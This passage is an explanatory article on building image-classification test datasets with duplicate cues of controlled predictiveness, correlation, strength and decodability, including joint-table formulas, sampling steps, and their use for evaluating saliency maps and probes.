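# Designing test datasets with duplicate cues of controlled correlation, predictiveness and strength

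## What is a testbed with duplicate cues?

A testbed with duplicate cues is a dataset, used to test machine-learning models, in which two or more properties of each input point to the same answer. A cue is any property of the input that carries information about the answer, such as an object's colour, its outline, or a watermark in the corner of a photograph. Cues are duplicates when they carry some or all of the same information. Researchers build these datasets to learn which cue a model uses when more than one would work, and to check whether explanation methods identify that cue correctly.

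The models are mostly classifiers, which take an input, such as an image, and return one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the labels of a training set. The researcher then measures accuracy, the share of correct labels, on a test set of images not used in training. Both sets usually come from a random split of one pool, so the test images follow the same statistical distribution as the training images, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Such a test can show that a network has merely memorised its training images, but not what it bases its labels for new images on.

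### Red ones and green fives

MNIST is a widely used collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An experimenter can keep only the 1s and 5s, and colour every 1 red and every 5 green. Colour is then a planted cue, meaning one that the experimenter adds by a known rule, while shape was already present in the handwriting. Either cue alone is enough to identify every image's label. The red-and-green colouring comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) uses almost the same dataset of 1s and 5s, but its two colour ranges overlap slightly, so some images have a colour that fits both classes.

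Suppose one network has learned to go by colour, another by shape, and a third by some combination of the two. Training fixed only the answers for red 1s and green 5s. Green 1s and red 5s never occurred, so nothing in the data settles what a network returns for them. With two open cases and two possible answers, exactly four rules over colour and shape fit everything the networks have seen:

| Rule | Red 1 | Green 5 | Green 1 | Red 5 |
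|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Both: "1" only if red and 1-shaped | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both: "1" if red or 1-shaped | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All four score 100% on ordinary test images. They differ only on green 1s and red 5s, which are conflict examples, inputs in which two cues point to different labels, and no random split of the original pool contains one. (Real networks produce graded scores and can weigh the cues in any proportion, so the table lists extreme cases.)

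*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point in terms of parameters. Suppose we arrange every combination of colour and shape in a grid and keep only the diagonal, where the two agree. Let Θ_diag be the set of parameter settings that classify the diagonal without error, and let Θ_colour and Θ_shape be the sets that classify the whole grid by colour and by shape. Θ_colour and Θ_shape both lie inside Θ_diag, but they don't overlap, because no function can return both "1" and "5" for a green 1. A perfect score on the diagonal therefore shows that a network's parameters are in Θ_diag, but not whether they are in Θ_colour, Θ_shape or neither.

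Datasets also tend to contain more cues than their builders list. Geirhos and colleagues describe a toy task of telling stars from moons, where each kind of object appears only in certain corners of the image. A network could solve it by shape or location, but it could also count white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Similarly, in the coloured digits, a handwritten 1 usually has less ink than a 5, so "shape" in the table covers at least two cues, one of which is the amount of ink.

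### Attribution methods, saliency maps and probes

An attribution method gives each part of an input a share of the credit for a model's output. For an image, the result is usually a saliency map, an image of the same size in which each value is the credit given to the pixel at that position. Methods define credit differently. Some measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly, and others use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that these are mathematical properties of the model's function, and that reading them as "importance" needs separate justification. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribution faithful when the features it highlights are the ones that influence the network's output.

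Coloured digits are awkward for testing saliency maps because the red is on the same strokes that form the 1. A map with one value per pixel could highlight much the same strokes whether the network uses colour or shape. Saliency maps are therefore easier to test when the two cues are in different places, for example with an object in the middle of the image and a mark in the corner.

A linear probe tests whether a property, such as colour, can be read from a network's activations, the list of numbers that each layer computes from its input. A researcher freezes the trained network, collects its activations for many images, and trains a simple classifier, built from weighted sums of those numbers, to name the property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the probes do not affect the network's own training and measure only how well a linear boundary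 separates the classes at a given layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how such studies catalogued the information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. For example, a probe may well read colour without error from the activations of a network that classifies purely by shape.

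A probe is itself a classifier, so it too can use one duplicate cue in place of the other. If a researcher trains it to name the colour on only red 1s and green 5s, it can succeed by using shape. The probe's images therefore have to include green 1s and red 5s, even if the network's images did not.

### Four quantities to control

The builder of a testbed wants to set four things. The first, predictiveness, is the probability that a cue alone points to the correct label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines it for two classes as ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)), where y is the label, coded +1 or −1, and z is the value of the cue. When the classes are equally common, a cue with a predictiveness of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a cue with a predictiveness of 1 always points to the correct label. Arjovsky and colleagues set predictiveness by random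 flips. They label images of digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), then flip the label of a quarter of the images, which gives shape a predictiveness of 0.75. Colour matches the final label with probability 0.8 in one training set, 0.9 in another and 0.1 in the test set, where it usually points to the wrong label.

Between-cue correlation is how strongly two cues vary together over the whole dataset, while within-class correlation is how strongly they vary together among examples that share a label. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, and colour and shape each indicate the right label 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the cues agree on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which gives a correlation of 0.64 over the whole dataset and zero within each class. If the errors always fall on the same images, the cues agree on every image and both correlations are 1. Each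 cue's predictiveness is 0.9 in both cases. Two cues that track the label will correlate for that reason alone, and a joint probability table, which lists how often each combination of label and cues occurs, separates this effect from any correlation within classes.

Signal strength is the size or intensity of a cue in the input, such as its pixel area, contrast or opacity. A faint pink tint can mark the 1s as reliably as a saturated red. This usage differs from an earlier formal notion of a feature's "strength", which Hermann and colleagues note mixed how well the feature predicts the label with how easily a model can extract it.

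Decodability is how accurately a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can predict the cue from the input or from a network's activations. It depends on the classifier as well as the cue. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) includes a cue that requires an "exclusive or" computation. In the smallest case, two pixels are each on or off, and the cue is whether they differ. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the pixels to a single cut-off, can't compute this however bright the pixels are, but a network with one hidden layer can.

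A shop with two signals shows how each of the four properties can change while the others stay the same. The shop has an illuminated panel that reads OPEN or SHUT and a lamp over the door, both on one switch. If the owner starts forgetting to turn the switch off after closing, the panel and lamp become less predictive of whether the shop is open, but they still agree with each other perfectly. If the owner then wires them to separate switches and forgets each just as often, but on different evenings, each is as predictive as before, but they now sometimes disagree. Replacing the panel with one twice the size changes only the signal strength, because passers-by already read the old one without mistakes. Finally, replacing the two words with their equivalents in a language that few passers-by know, in letters of the same size and brightness, lowers only the decodability.

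Hermann and colleagues use a further term, availability, for whatever makes a model more likely to use a cue than the cue's statistics alone would warrant. They propose two factors that affect it: amplification, which scales a cue up or repeats it, and nesting, which puts a cue through layers of nonlinear transformation. Amplification is close to signal strength, and nesting tends to reduce decodability. Because availability concerns what a model will tend to use, the builder cannot set it directly and needs experiments to find out whether a given change to the input raises it.

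### Data-level truth and model-level truth

Data-level truth is what the dataset's construction establishes about which cues are informative. For the red 1s and green 5s, either colour or shape is enough to tell the classes apart, regardless of which network is trained. Model-level truth is which cues a particular trained model uses. It is measured by reliance, the extent to which the model's output depends on a cue. Measuring reliance requires an intervention, in which someone changes or removes the cue and records what happens to the output. The four rules in the table have the same data-level truth, but each has a different model-level truth.

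If only one cue in a dataset predicts the label, high accuracy shows that a model uses that cue. Suppose each digit is given a label by coin flip and then coloured according to that label. Shape now carries no information about the label, so a model that ignores colour can't expect to beat 50%, and one that scores 95% on a large test set must be using colour. Zhou and colleagues build their datasets on this argument because, as long as the original content of the images still predicts the label, a model could ignore a planted cue even if that cue matches the label perfectly. When a second cue is also enough to predict the label, high accuracy no longer shows which cue the model uses.

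Zhang and colleagues argue that almost any cue splits into duplicates when examined closely. In a dataset of squares and circles, a network could identify squares by their corners or their straight edges, even if the designer treats the square as a single cue. They connect this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models are equally accurate but use different information. They conclude that a designed dataset alone never establishes what information a model uses, so they also set the network's weights by hand.

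Others accept an approximation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of a family of saliency methods, places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that are unrelated to the class. It treats the shape's pixels as the correct attribution and any credit to the background as an error. The objection from *AttributionLab* applies to requiring a map to highlight the entire shape, since a network may need only part of it. Counting credit to the background as an error looks safer, but it can also be wrong. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe suppressors, features that carry no information about the label but help a model clean up features that do. For example, if the lighting varies at random from image to image, a network can read a digit's colour more accurately by estimating the light from the background and correcting for it. The network then uses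 the background even though it carries no information about the label.

Whether an attribution should reflect the model or the data depends on who is using it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a refused loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, because changing anything else will not change the decision. The biologist wants to find every gene that is informative about a patient's response to a drug, including genes that a particular model doesn't use. For the game-theoretic attributions that Chen and colleagues study, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the version suited to the model and the version suited to the data agree when features are uncorrelated and differ when they are correlated. Duplicate cues are the extreme case of correlation, so an evaluation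 that uses them has to state whether it scores attributions against the model or the data.

### Why plant cues in real data?

Real-world photographs contain many duplicate cues. In a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, cows mostly appear on green pasture and camels mostly on sand. Nobody set those proportions, and they can't be adjusted one at a time, because a photographer who seeks out cows on beaches also changes the light, the distance and probably the animals' posture. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, give an example from epidemiology. Samples from the United States and the United Kingdom dominated the genetic data on the COVID-19 virus, and air links matter more than distance in how such diseases spread, so data from well-connected rich countries can introduce a sampling bias and a confounding factor together. Hermann and Lampinen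 state that the relations between features and labels can't be directly controlled in datasets like ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Attribution methods are even harder to test on such data because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, the misleading correlations that a method ought to find are unknown by definition, so its output can't be checked against them.

Fully synthetic data solve this by letting the experimenter adjust everything, but they may not resemble the inputs a network receives in use. Semi-synthetic data are a compromise in which the experimenter adds cues to real images. The coloured digits, for example, keep the slant, thickness and occasional illegibility of real handwriting. Clark and colleagues start from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, clutter included, and lay a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. This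 gives the watermark alone a predictiveness of exactly 0.8. In a second version they put it on half of each class, which lowers its predictiveness to 0.5 without changing its appearance.

The builder knows the planted cue completely but knows little about the rest of the image, and can only estimate how well ears, fur or a sofa in the background predict "cat". Zhou and colleagues limit how predictive these other features can be by flipping labels at random, as Arjovsky and colleagues do for digits. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so no two-class model that ignores the planted cue can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. This makes the dataset somewhat less realistic, because the animal in the picture no longer determines the label.

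## How can predictiveness and correlation between cues be set separately?

Flipping a quarter of the labels sets how often one cue is right. With two cues, the builder also chooses whether they are wrong on the same images or on different ones, which sets how strongly they correlate. A four-cell table can specify both choices, with one cell for each combination of right and wrong cues.

### The joint table

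Suppose the builder takes a pile of photographs and gives each one the label "heads" or "tails" by coin flip, so that nothing already in the picture predicts the label. They then plant two cues. Cue A is a frame, red for heads and blue for tails. Cue B is a symbol in the corner, a circle for heads and a square for tails. To make a cue less than perfect, the builder gives some images the wrong frame or the wrong symbol. Let pA and pB be the predictiveness of the two cues, and let a be the probability that both are right on the same image. The other three cells follow by subtraction:

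| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | a | pA − a | pA |
| A wrong | pB − a | 1 − pA − pB + a | 1 − pA |
| Total | pB | 1 − pB | 1 |

The errors here are symmetric, meaning that the same four probabilities hold for heads and for tails. (Without symmetry, each label would need a table of its own.)

No cell can be negative, and this limits a on both sides:

max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ a ≤ min(pA, pB)

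Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, give the same limits for any two yes-or-no outcomes.

The cues agree when both are right or both are wrong, because with only two labels two wrong cues must point to the same one. Adding those two cells gives

P(agree) = 1 − pA − pB + 2a.

To get the correlation, code each cue as +1 when it points to heads and −1 when it points to tails. Each value occurs half the time, so each cue has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation is the average of the product of the two. That product is +1 when the cues agree and −1 when they don't, so

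correlation = 2 × P(agree) − 1.

A builder who wants a particular correlation c can solve for the cell they need: a = (pA + pB)/2 − 1/4 + c/4.

The builder can choose the correlation after choosing both predictiveness values, but only within a range. When pA + pB is at least 1, the range runs from 2(pA + pB) − 3 to 1 − 2|pA − pB|, and it is narrow for very predictive cues. Two cues that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of images, even if they are never wrong together, so their correlation is at least 0.8. Uncorrelated cues have to be less predictive, for instance each right 75% of the time and never wrong together.

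These limits can also be described geometrically. In *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes*, Huber and Marić (2017) take three balanced binary variables and treat the three pairwise probabilities of agreement as the coordinates of a point. The achievable points fill a tetrahedron with corners (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). If the variables are the label, A and B, in that order, these corners correspond to "both right", "only A right", "only B right" and "both wrong". Every possible dataset is a mixture of the corners, weighted by the four cells of the table.

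### Three datasets from the same two cues

If A is right 90% of the time and B 80% of the time, the limits allow any a from 0.70 to 0.80. The table below shows both ends of that range and a = 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), where the errors are independent given the label. Counts are per 10,000 images.

| | a = 0.70 | a = 0.72 | a = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7,000 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Only A right | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
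| Only B right | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Conflict examples | 3,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Correlation, whole dataset | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Correlation within each class | −0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Best possible accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Information B adds to A (bits) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The 0.48 in the middle column arises only because both cues predict the label. When the cues' errors are independent, their correlation over the whole dataset equals (2pA − 1)(2pB − 1). The within-class correlation is (a − pA·pB) / √(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB)), which is zero exactly when a = pA·pB.

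At a = 0.80, B is never right where A is wrong, so A is right on all thousand conflict examples. A test set with this composition can show a model being misled by B, but it has no image on which following B would correct an error caused by following A.

Perfect duplicates, like colour and shape in the red 1s and green 5s, leave both disagreement cells empty, so the builder has to make conflict images separately. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for objects and textures. One test split keeps the training match rate, and in another the object and texture always indicate different classes.

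The sign of a correlation can mislead when a duplicate cue is coded in reverse. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri, 2022) builds duplicates by negation, so the copy is 0 whenever the original is 1. The raw correlation between the two columns is −1, but they carry identical information and never conflict. The four cells avoid this confusion because they record which label each cue points to, regardless of how the cue is coded in the file.

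A noisy duplicate of the target can match it more often than any single feature that defines it. In one dataset from the same collection, the target is 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1 or X3 and X4 are both 1, and two extra features each match the target at random 70% of the time. If X1 to X4 are fair coin flips, each of them matches the target only 68.75% of the time. Kamalov and colleagues ran four feature-selection procedures on these data, and the procedures had trouble separating the four defining features from the duplicates and the noisy matches. At least for the negated copies, separating them from the originals seems a lot to expect, since nothing in the data favours a feature over its negation.

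### Accuracy cannot show whether B is used, but log loss can

The best possible accuracy stays at 0.90 in all three datasets because the best guess is always the label that A indicates. When the cues agree, B indicates the same label, and when they disagree, A is right more often than B. A model that uses both cues optimally will therefore return the same labels as one that uses A optimally and ignores the corner symbol.

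B can change how confident the model should be. At a = 0.70, the cues are never wrong together, so the model should give their shared label a probability of 1 when they agree, but give A's label a probability of only 2/3 when they disagree. At a = 0.80, the cues disagree only when B is wrong and A is right, so A's label is certain when they disagree. When they agree, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both are wrong.

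Log loss shows this difference. It is the average, over test images, of −log2 of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits and a probability of 0.1 gives 3.32. The best model that uses only A always gives A's label a probability of 0.9 and averages 0.469 bits. The best model that uses both cues averages 0.28, 0.36 and 0.45 bits in the three datasets. The last row of the table lists the reductions from using B as well as A. Each reduction is the conditional mutual information between B and the label given A, which is the uncertainty about the label that B removes once A is known.

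If a model's log loss is reliably below 0.469, it must be using something besides A, and in a dataset with coin-flip labels and two planted cues, that something is B. A higher log loss proves little, since an overconfident network can use B and still score badly. The test is also weak where the cues nearly coincide. On 10,000 images, the average log loss of an A-only model has a standard error of about 0.01 bits, which is small compared with a reduction of 0.19 but close to one of 0.016, the unrounded figure for a = 0.80.

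A single cue can carry more information about the class than another and still predict it less accurately. Information and accuracy rise together here because the classes are balanced and the errors symmetric. Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2012), in *On the Potential Inadequacy of Mutual Information for Feature Selection*, compare two medical tests for a condition whose two classes have probabilities of 0.316 and 0.684. The first test carries 0.089 bits about the class and leaves an error rate of 0.255. The second carries 0.236 bits but leaves an error rate of 0.316, which a doctor could match by always guessing the more common class. One of its results is almost conclusive and the other leaves the odds near even, so the best guess is the same after either. Frénay and colleagues also found that about 20% of random pairs of binary problems ranked in opposite orders by information and by error.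 A testbed with asymmetric errors should therefore report both information and error rate.

Using more than two cues can raise accuracy. If three cues are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The plateau at 0.90 occurs only with a pair of two-valued cues, because there is no third cue to break a tie.

### Drawing the images

The table leads directly to a sampling procedure. For pA = 0.9, pB = 0.8 and a target correlation of 0.48, it goes as follows:

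1. Compute a = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 − 0.25 + 0.48/4 = 0.72, and check that it lies between 0.70 and 0.80.
2. Compute the four cells: 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02.
3. Give half of the images each label, by coin flip or by exact count.
4. For each image, draw one random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.72, both cues are right. From there to 0.90 only A is right, from 0.90 to 0.98 only B is right, and above 0.98 both are wrong.
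5. Turn right and wrong into a frame and a symbol, using the image's label, and render them.
6. Count the eight combinations of label, frame and symbol in the finished files and compare them with the plan.

Step 4 uses one random number for both cues. Separate random numbers would give each cue the right predictiveness, but the cues' errors would always be independent, so every dataset would have a = pA·pB.

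For small datasets, it is better to shuffle the images and then fill the cells by exact count. With 5,000 images per label, the counts are 3,600, 900, 400 and 100. Random draws are harmless at this size, but on the 50 samples that Kamalov and colleagues use by default, the number of matches for a cue with a nominal match rate of 70% has a standard deviation of about 3. The actual match rate could easily be 64% in one copy of the dataset and 76% in the next. Without shuffling, if the files happen to be in order of brightness or date, the errors will correlate with that property.

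If cue A is already in the images, as a digit's shape is, the builder can't choose its value but can set its predictiveness by flipping labels. The builder then records which images have a shape that points to the wrong label, and sets B according to whether A is right. B should be right with probability a/pA where A is right and (pB − a)/(1 − pA) where A is wrong, where pA and pB are the fractions of images on which each cue is right and a is the fraction on which both are. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.8, both probabilities are 0.8 at a = 0.72. They are about 0.89 and 0 at a = 0.80, and about 0.78 and 1 at a = 0.70. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same probability in both cases for their coloured digits, so the colour and shape errors are independent given the label.

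A familiar alternative is to draw two correlated values from a normal distribution and cut each at a threshold. Wong and Ben Chaouch show that this usually misses the target correlation, because the cut maps many values to one and so changes the correlation. For balanced cues, underlying values with a correlation of 0.48 produce cues with a correlation of 0.32, and producing cues with a correlation of 0.48 requires underlying values with a correlation of 0.68. This correction works for any single pair. With several cues, however, the corrected correlations may not be possible together in one normal distribution, even when a valid joint table for the cues exists.

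Adding a third cue gives eight patterns of right and wrong instead of four. Checking each pair against its limits is still useful but no longer enough. Huber and Marić consider three balanced binary variables that each correlate at −0.4 with the other two. Each pair is possible by itself, and three normally distributed variables could have these correlations, but three binary variables can't. At least two of them must agree on any draw, so the three pairwise agreement probabilities must sum to at least 1, and here they sum to 0.9. Wong and Ben Chaouch handle the general case by treating the cell probabilities as unknowns and writing every requirement as a linear equation. Standard software then either finds a table or proves that none exists. The number of cells doubles with each added variable, but this is manageable for a handful of cues.

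Even when a table exists, the pairwise settings may not determine it. For example, if three cues are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent for every pair, the probability that all three are right can still be anything from 0.48 to 0.52. As that probability rises, the accuracy of a majority vote falls from 0.96 to 0.88. Two testbeds with the same predictiveness and pairwise correlations can therefore differ by eight percentage points in the best accuracy available, so a builder with three or more cues should publish the whole table.

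### More than two classes

With K equally common classes, a cue takes K values, one for each class, and chance is 1/K instead of 0.5. Park and colleagues let a texture match the object's class with probability p and otherwise choose one of the other classes at random. They measure the result by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the texture T reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

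I(Y;T) = log2 K + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(K − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the cue. Given the cue, the class it points to has probability p, and each of the others has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The last two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains. The formula gives zero at p = 1/K and log2 K at p = 1.

For K = 10 classes and p = 0.9, the terms are 3.32 − 0.14 − 0.65, so the cue carries about 2.54 bits. A two-class cue with the same p carries 0.53 bits. A cue with p = 0.5 carries 0.74 bits with ten classes and none with two. Predictiveness figures from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable.

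Equal steps in the match rate p are unequal steps in information. Park and colleagues use match rates of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 for their ten-class data, which correspond to 0, 0.13, 0.74, 1.72 and 3.32 bits. Nearly half of the range lies in the last step. If a model's behaviour changes sharply between 0.75 and 1, this could be due to a threshold in the model or to the size of the step in information. A few extra settings, such as 0.85 and 0.95, would help to distinguish the two.

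The formula holds only when wrong values are spread evenly. If a wrong cue always points to the next class in the list, the texture for class 4 appears only on objects of class 4 and, by mistake, class 3. The predictiveness is still 0.9, but a texture now narrows the label to two candidates, so the information rises from 2.54 to 2.85 bits.

For two cues the four cells work as before, with one complication. Two wrong cues no longer have to agree, since they can point to different wrong classes. If s is the probability that they name the same class when both are wrong, then

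P(agree) = a + s(1 − pA − pB + a).

With two classes, two wrong cues must indicate the same class, so s is 1. With ten classes and independent choices among the wrong ones, s is 1/9. In the a = 0.80 dataset, both cues are wrong on 1,000 images, and with s = 1/9 they indicate different classes on about 889 of them. This raises the number of disagreements from 1,000 to about 1,889. An evaluation that counts how often a model follows A or B on conflict examples should exclude those 889 images or count them separately, because neither cue is right on them.

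Unordered classes have no natural numerical coding, so the builder also needs a substitute for the ordinary correlation. One option is (K × P(agree) − 1)/(K − 1), which is 0 for unrelated cues and 1 for cues that always agree. It reduces to the earlier formula when K = 2. Under the symmetric construction, it equals the correlation between the indicators "A points to class k" and "B points to class k" for any class k.

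### When one cue defines the label

In many published testbeds, one of the two cues is the label. For example, the class is the object's shape, and the experimenter adds a colour that matches it with probability p. In the joint table, this means pA = 1, so the lower and upper limits on a both equal pB, and a can't be set separately. The choice of p therefore fixes both B's predictiveness, which is p, and its correlation with A, which is 2p − 1 with two classes.

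*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes small greyscale pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and adds a shortcut to each image, either a coloured patch, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the clothing class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, where chance is 0.1. At these settings it carries about 0.74, 1.97 and 2.88 bits of information about the class. The paper calls this probability a shortcut correlation. Park and colleagues call the same kind of setting cue precision, and Hermann and Lampinen, who use a dataset of coloured and textured shapes, describe theirs as a correlation between features. Despite the different names, all three experiments vary how often a second cue matches the one that defines the label.

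This design is sensible for testing whether a model will use a cue that it doesn't need, but it can't separate two explanations for the result. If a model relies on colour more at p = 0.95 than at p = 0.8, the reason could be that colour predicts the label better, or that colour and shape coincide so often that few training images distinguish them. The design also has no images on which colour predicts the label correctly and shape doesn't, so colour can help a model only where it has failed to identify the shape.

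Hermann and Lampinen come closer to separate control in a second dataset, which consists of strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carries an easy cue and the other half a hard one. They keep the hard cue matching the label at a rate of 0.9 and vary the easy cue's rate from 0.5 to 1. This also changes the correlation between the cues, which rises from 0 to 0.8 if their errors are independent given the label.

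To vary one quantity with the other fixed, the builder has to adjust a in each condition. With A at 0.9, four datasets suffice for a first comparison:

| | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| B right 70% of the time | a = 0.65 | a = 0.70 |
| B right 80% of the time | a = 0.70 | a = 0.75 |

B's predictiveness changes down each column, while the correlation over the whole dataset, and with it the number of conflict examples, stays the same. Along each row, that correlation changes and B's predictiveness stays the same. Moving down a column also changes the within-class correlation, which goes from 0.15 to −0.17 in the left-hand column. In general, a builder who changes pB can hold only one of the two correlations fixed, and should say which. They should fix the whole-dataset correlation if they are concerned with how often the cues disagree in training, or the within-class correlation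 if they are concerned with whether the cues share errors.

### Mismatch and overlap

So far, every imperfect cue has been weakened by mismatch, meaning the frame is clearly red or clearly blue but has the wrong color on some images. The other common way to weaken a cue is to let its values overlap between classes, for instance by choosing the frame's shade from a range of reds for heads and a range of purples for tails, with some shades in both ranges. The two methods produce different cues, though the cues can be equally predictive.

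Suppose a numerical cue is close to +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Under mismatch, the builder swaps the two values on 10% of images. The cue's predictiveness is then 0.9, but a perfect reader can still identify the value every time. Under overlap, the builder instead adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.78, which puts 10% of values on the wrong side of zero. Predictiveness is again 0.9, but now even a perfect reader can identify the original value only 90% of the time. Overlap therefore lowers decodability along with predictiveness, so if a trained network neglects the cue, the builder can't tell which of the two was responsible.

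The overlapping cue also carries more information than the mismatched one, about 0.65 bits compared with 0.53, because some of its values are more reliable than others. A value of +2 almost certainly means heads, while +0.1 is close to a coin flip. For the same reason, overlap removes the accuracy plateau described earlier. If two cues are right 90% and 80% of the time, with independent noise, a model that weighs them together can reach about 94% accuracy when they are overlapping cues but only 90% when they are mismatched. High accuracy can therefore show that a model uses both overlapping cues. This makes the test simpler, but it no longer separates how predictive a cue is from how easy it is to read.

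*Predicting with High Correlation Features* (Arpit, Xiong and Socher, 2019) uses two datasets, each with 500 numerical cues that are independent given the label. The first varies predictiveness through mismatch: each cue centres on the label's value with its own probability and on the opposite value otherwise. A cue with a probability near 0 is as useful as one near 1, because it reliably indicates the opposite label. In the second, each cue always centres on the right value but sometimes has ten times the variance. At the reported settings, every cue in this second dataset has a predictiveness of essentially 1, although the extra variance is meant to make cues less reliable. The wider distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 around centres at +1 and −1, so the midpoint is ten standard deviations away and the classes practically never overlap. Extra variance weakens a cue only if some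 of its values fall on the other class's side of the midpoint, and a builder who uses it should compute how often that happens.

The same check can be applied to the red 1s and green 5s in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, which describes colour as weakly correlated with the labels and shape as strongly correlated. For the digit 1, the red value runs from 115 to 256 and the green value from 0 to 141. These ranges are swapped for the digit 5, so colours with both values between 115 and 141 occur with either digit. If the colours are spread evenly over those ranges, this shared region holds (26/141)², or 3.4%, of each class, and a guess within it is right half the time. Colour then has a predictiveness of about 0.98, against 1 for shape, and a network that relied on colour instead of shape would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy.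 Lowering the predictiveness of colour to 0.8 by overlap alone, with ranges of the same width, would require the shared region to cover 40% of each class, which would make the typical 1 and the typical 5 much closer in colour. Mismatch could achieve the same predictiveness with the original reds and greens, by swapping them on one image in five.

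## How can a cue be made stronger or easier to read without becoming more predictive?

A builder can change a cue's strength or decodability without changing its predictiveness by keeping the rule that links the cue to the label and altering only how the cue appears in the input. Suppose a coloured frame matches the label on 90% of images. The match rate stays at 90% if the builder doubles the frame's width, halves its opacity, or replaces it with a code that takes several steps to work out. The joint table of label and cues also stays the same, but a network trained on the new images may rely on a different cue. In contrast, letting a cue's values overlap between classes lowers both its predictiveness and its decodability.

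### Size, contrast, opacity and repetition

A builder can strengthen a visual cue by enlarging it, raising its contrast or opacity, or repeating it elsewhere in the image. The change has to apply to every value of the cue, including in images where the cue is wrong. If red frames become wider and blue ones don't, width becomes a third cue that duplicates colour perfectly. A larger mark can also hide part of the other cue, so it is safer to reserve the same area in every version of the dataset and vary the mark inside it.

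Strength affects decodability too, but only up to a point. Suppose a mark brightens each of m pixels by 2 grey levels for heads and darkens them by 2 for tails, while the photograph underneath varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 20. The best reading averages over the whole mark and is correct with probability Φ(2√m/20), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 100 pixels the reading is right 84% of the time, with 400 pixels 98%, and with 1,600 pixels more than 99.99%. Any further enlargement raises the mark's strength but leaves its decodability practically unchanged. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so a real mark would need to be larger or more opaque to reach this plateau.)

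A builder who wants to vary strength alone should keep the cue strong enough to stay on the plateau, because a fainter cue also supplies less usable information about the label. For example, if a cue matches the label on 90% of images but a reader gets the cue's value right only 84% of the time, the reader will get the label right on only 77% of images.

Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues (2022) in which each image combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the texture also filled the background. As the researchers reduced the background's opacity, pretrained networks increasingly classified the images by shape.

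### Linear, XOR and nested codings

Changing how a cue is coded can make it harder to read without changing its strength. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough to read a linear cue but not an XOR ("exclusive or") cue, in which each of the two inputs alone has a predictiveness of 0.5.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) extends XOR to a cue with adjustable difficulty. The cue is a string of d random bits, about half of which are relevant, and its value is whether the number of 1s among the relevant bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which bits are relevant, and any subset that omits even one of them gives no information about the cue's value. The label agrees with the cue with probability α, so α sets predictiveness and d sets difficulty. A longer string also takes up more of the input, so a harder cue is, if anything, stronger when strength is measured by area.

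Nesting similarly makes a numerical cue harder to read. Its nonlinear layers are meant to preserve the information, so a reader could in principle undo them, but each extra layer makes this harder.

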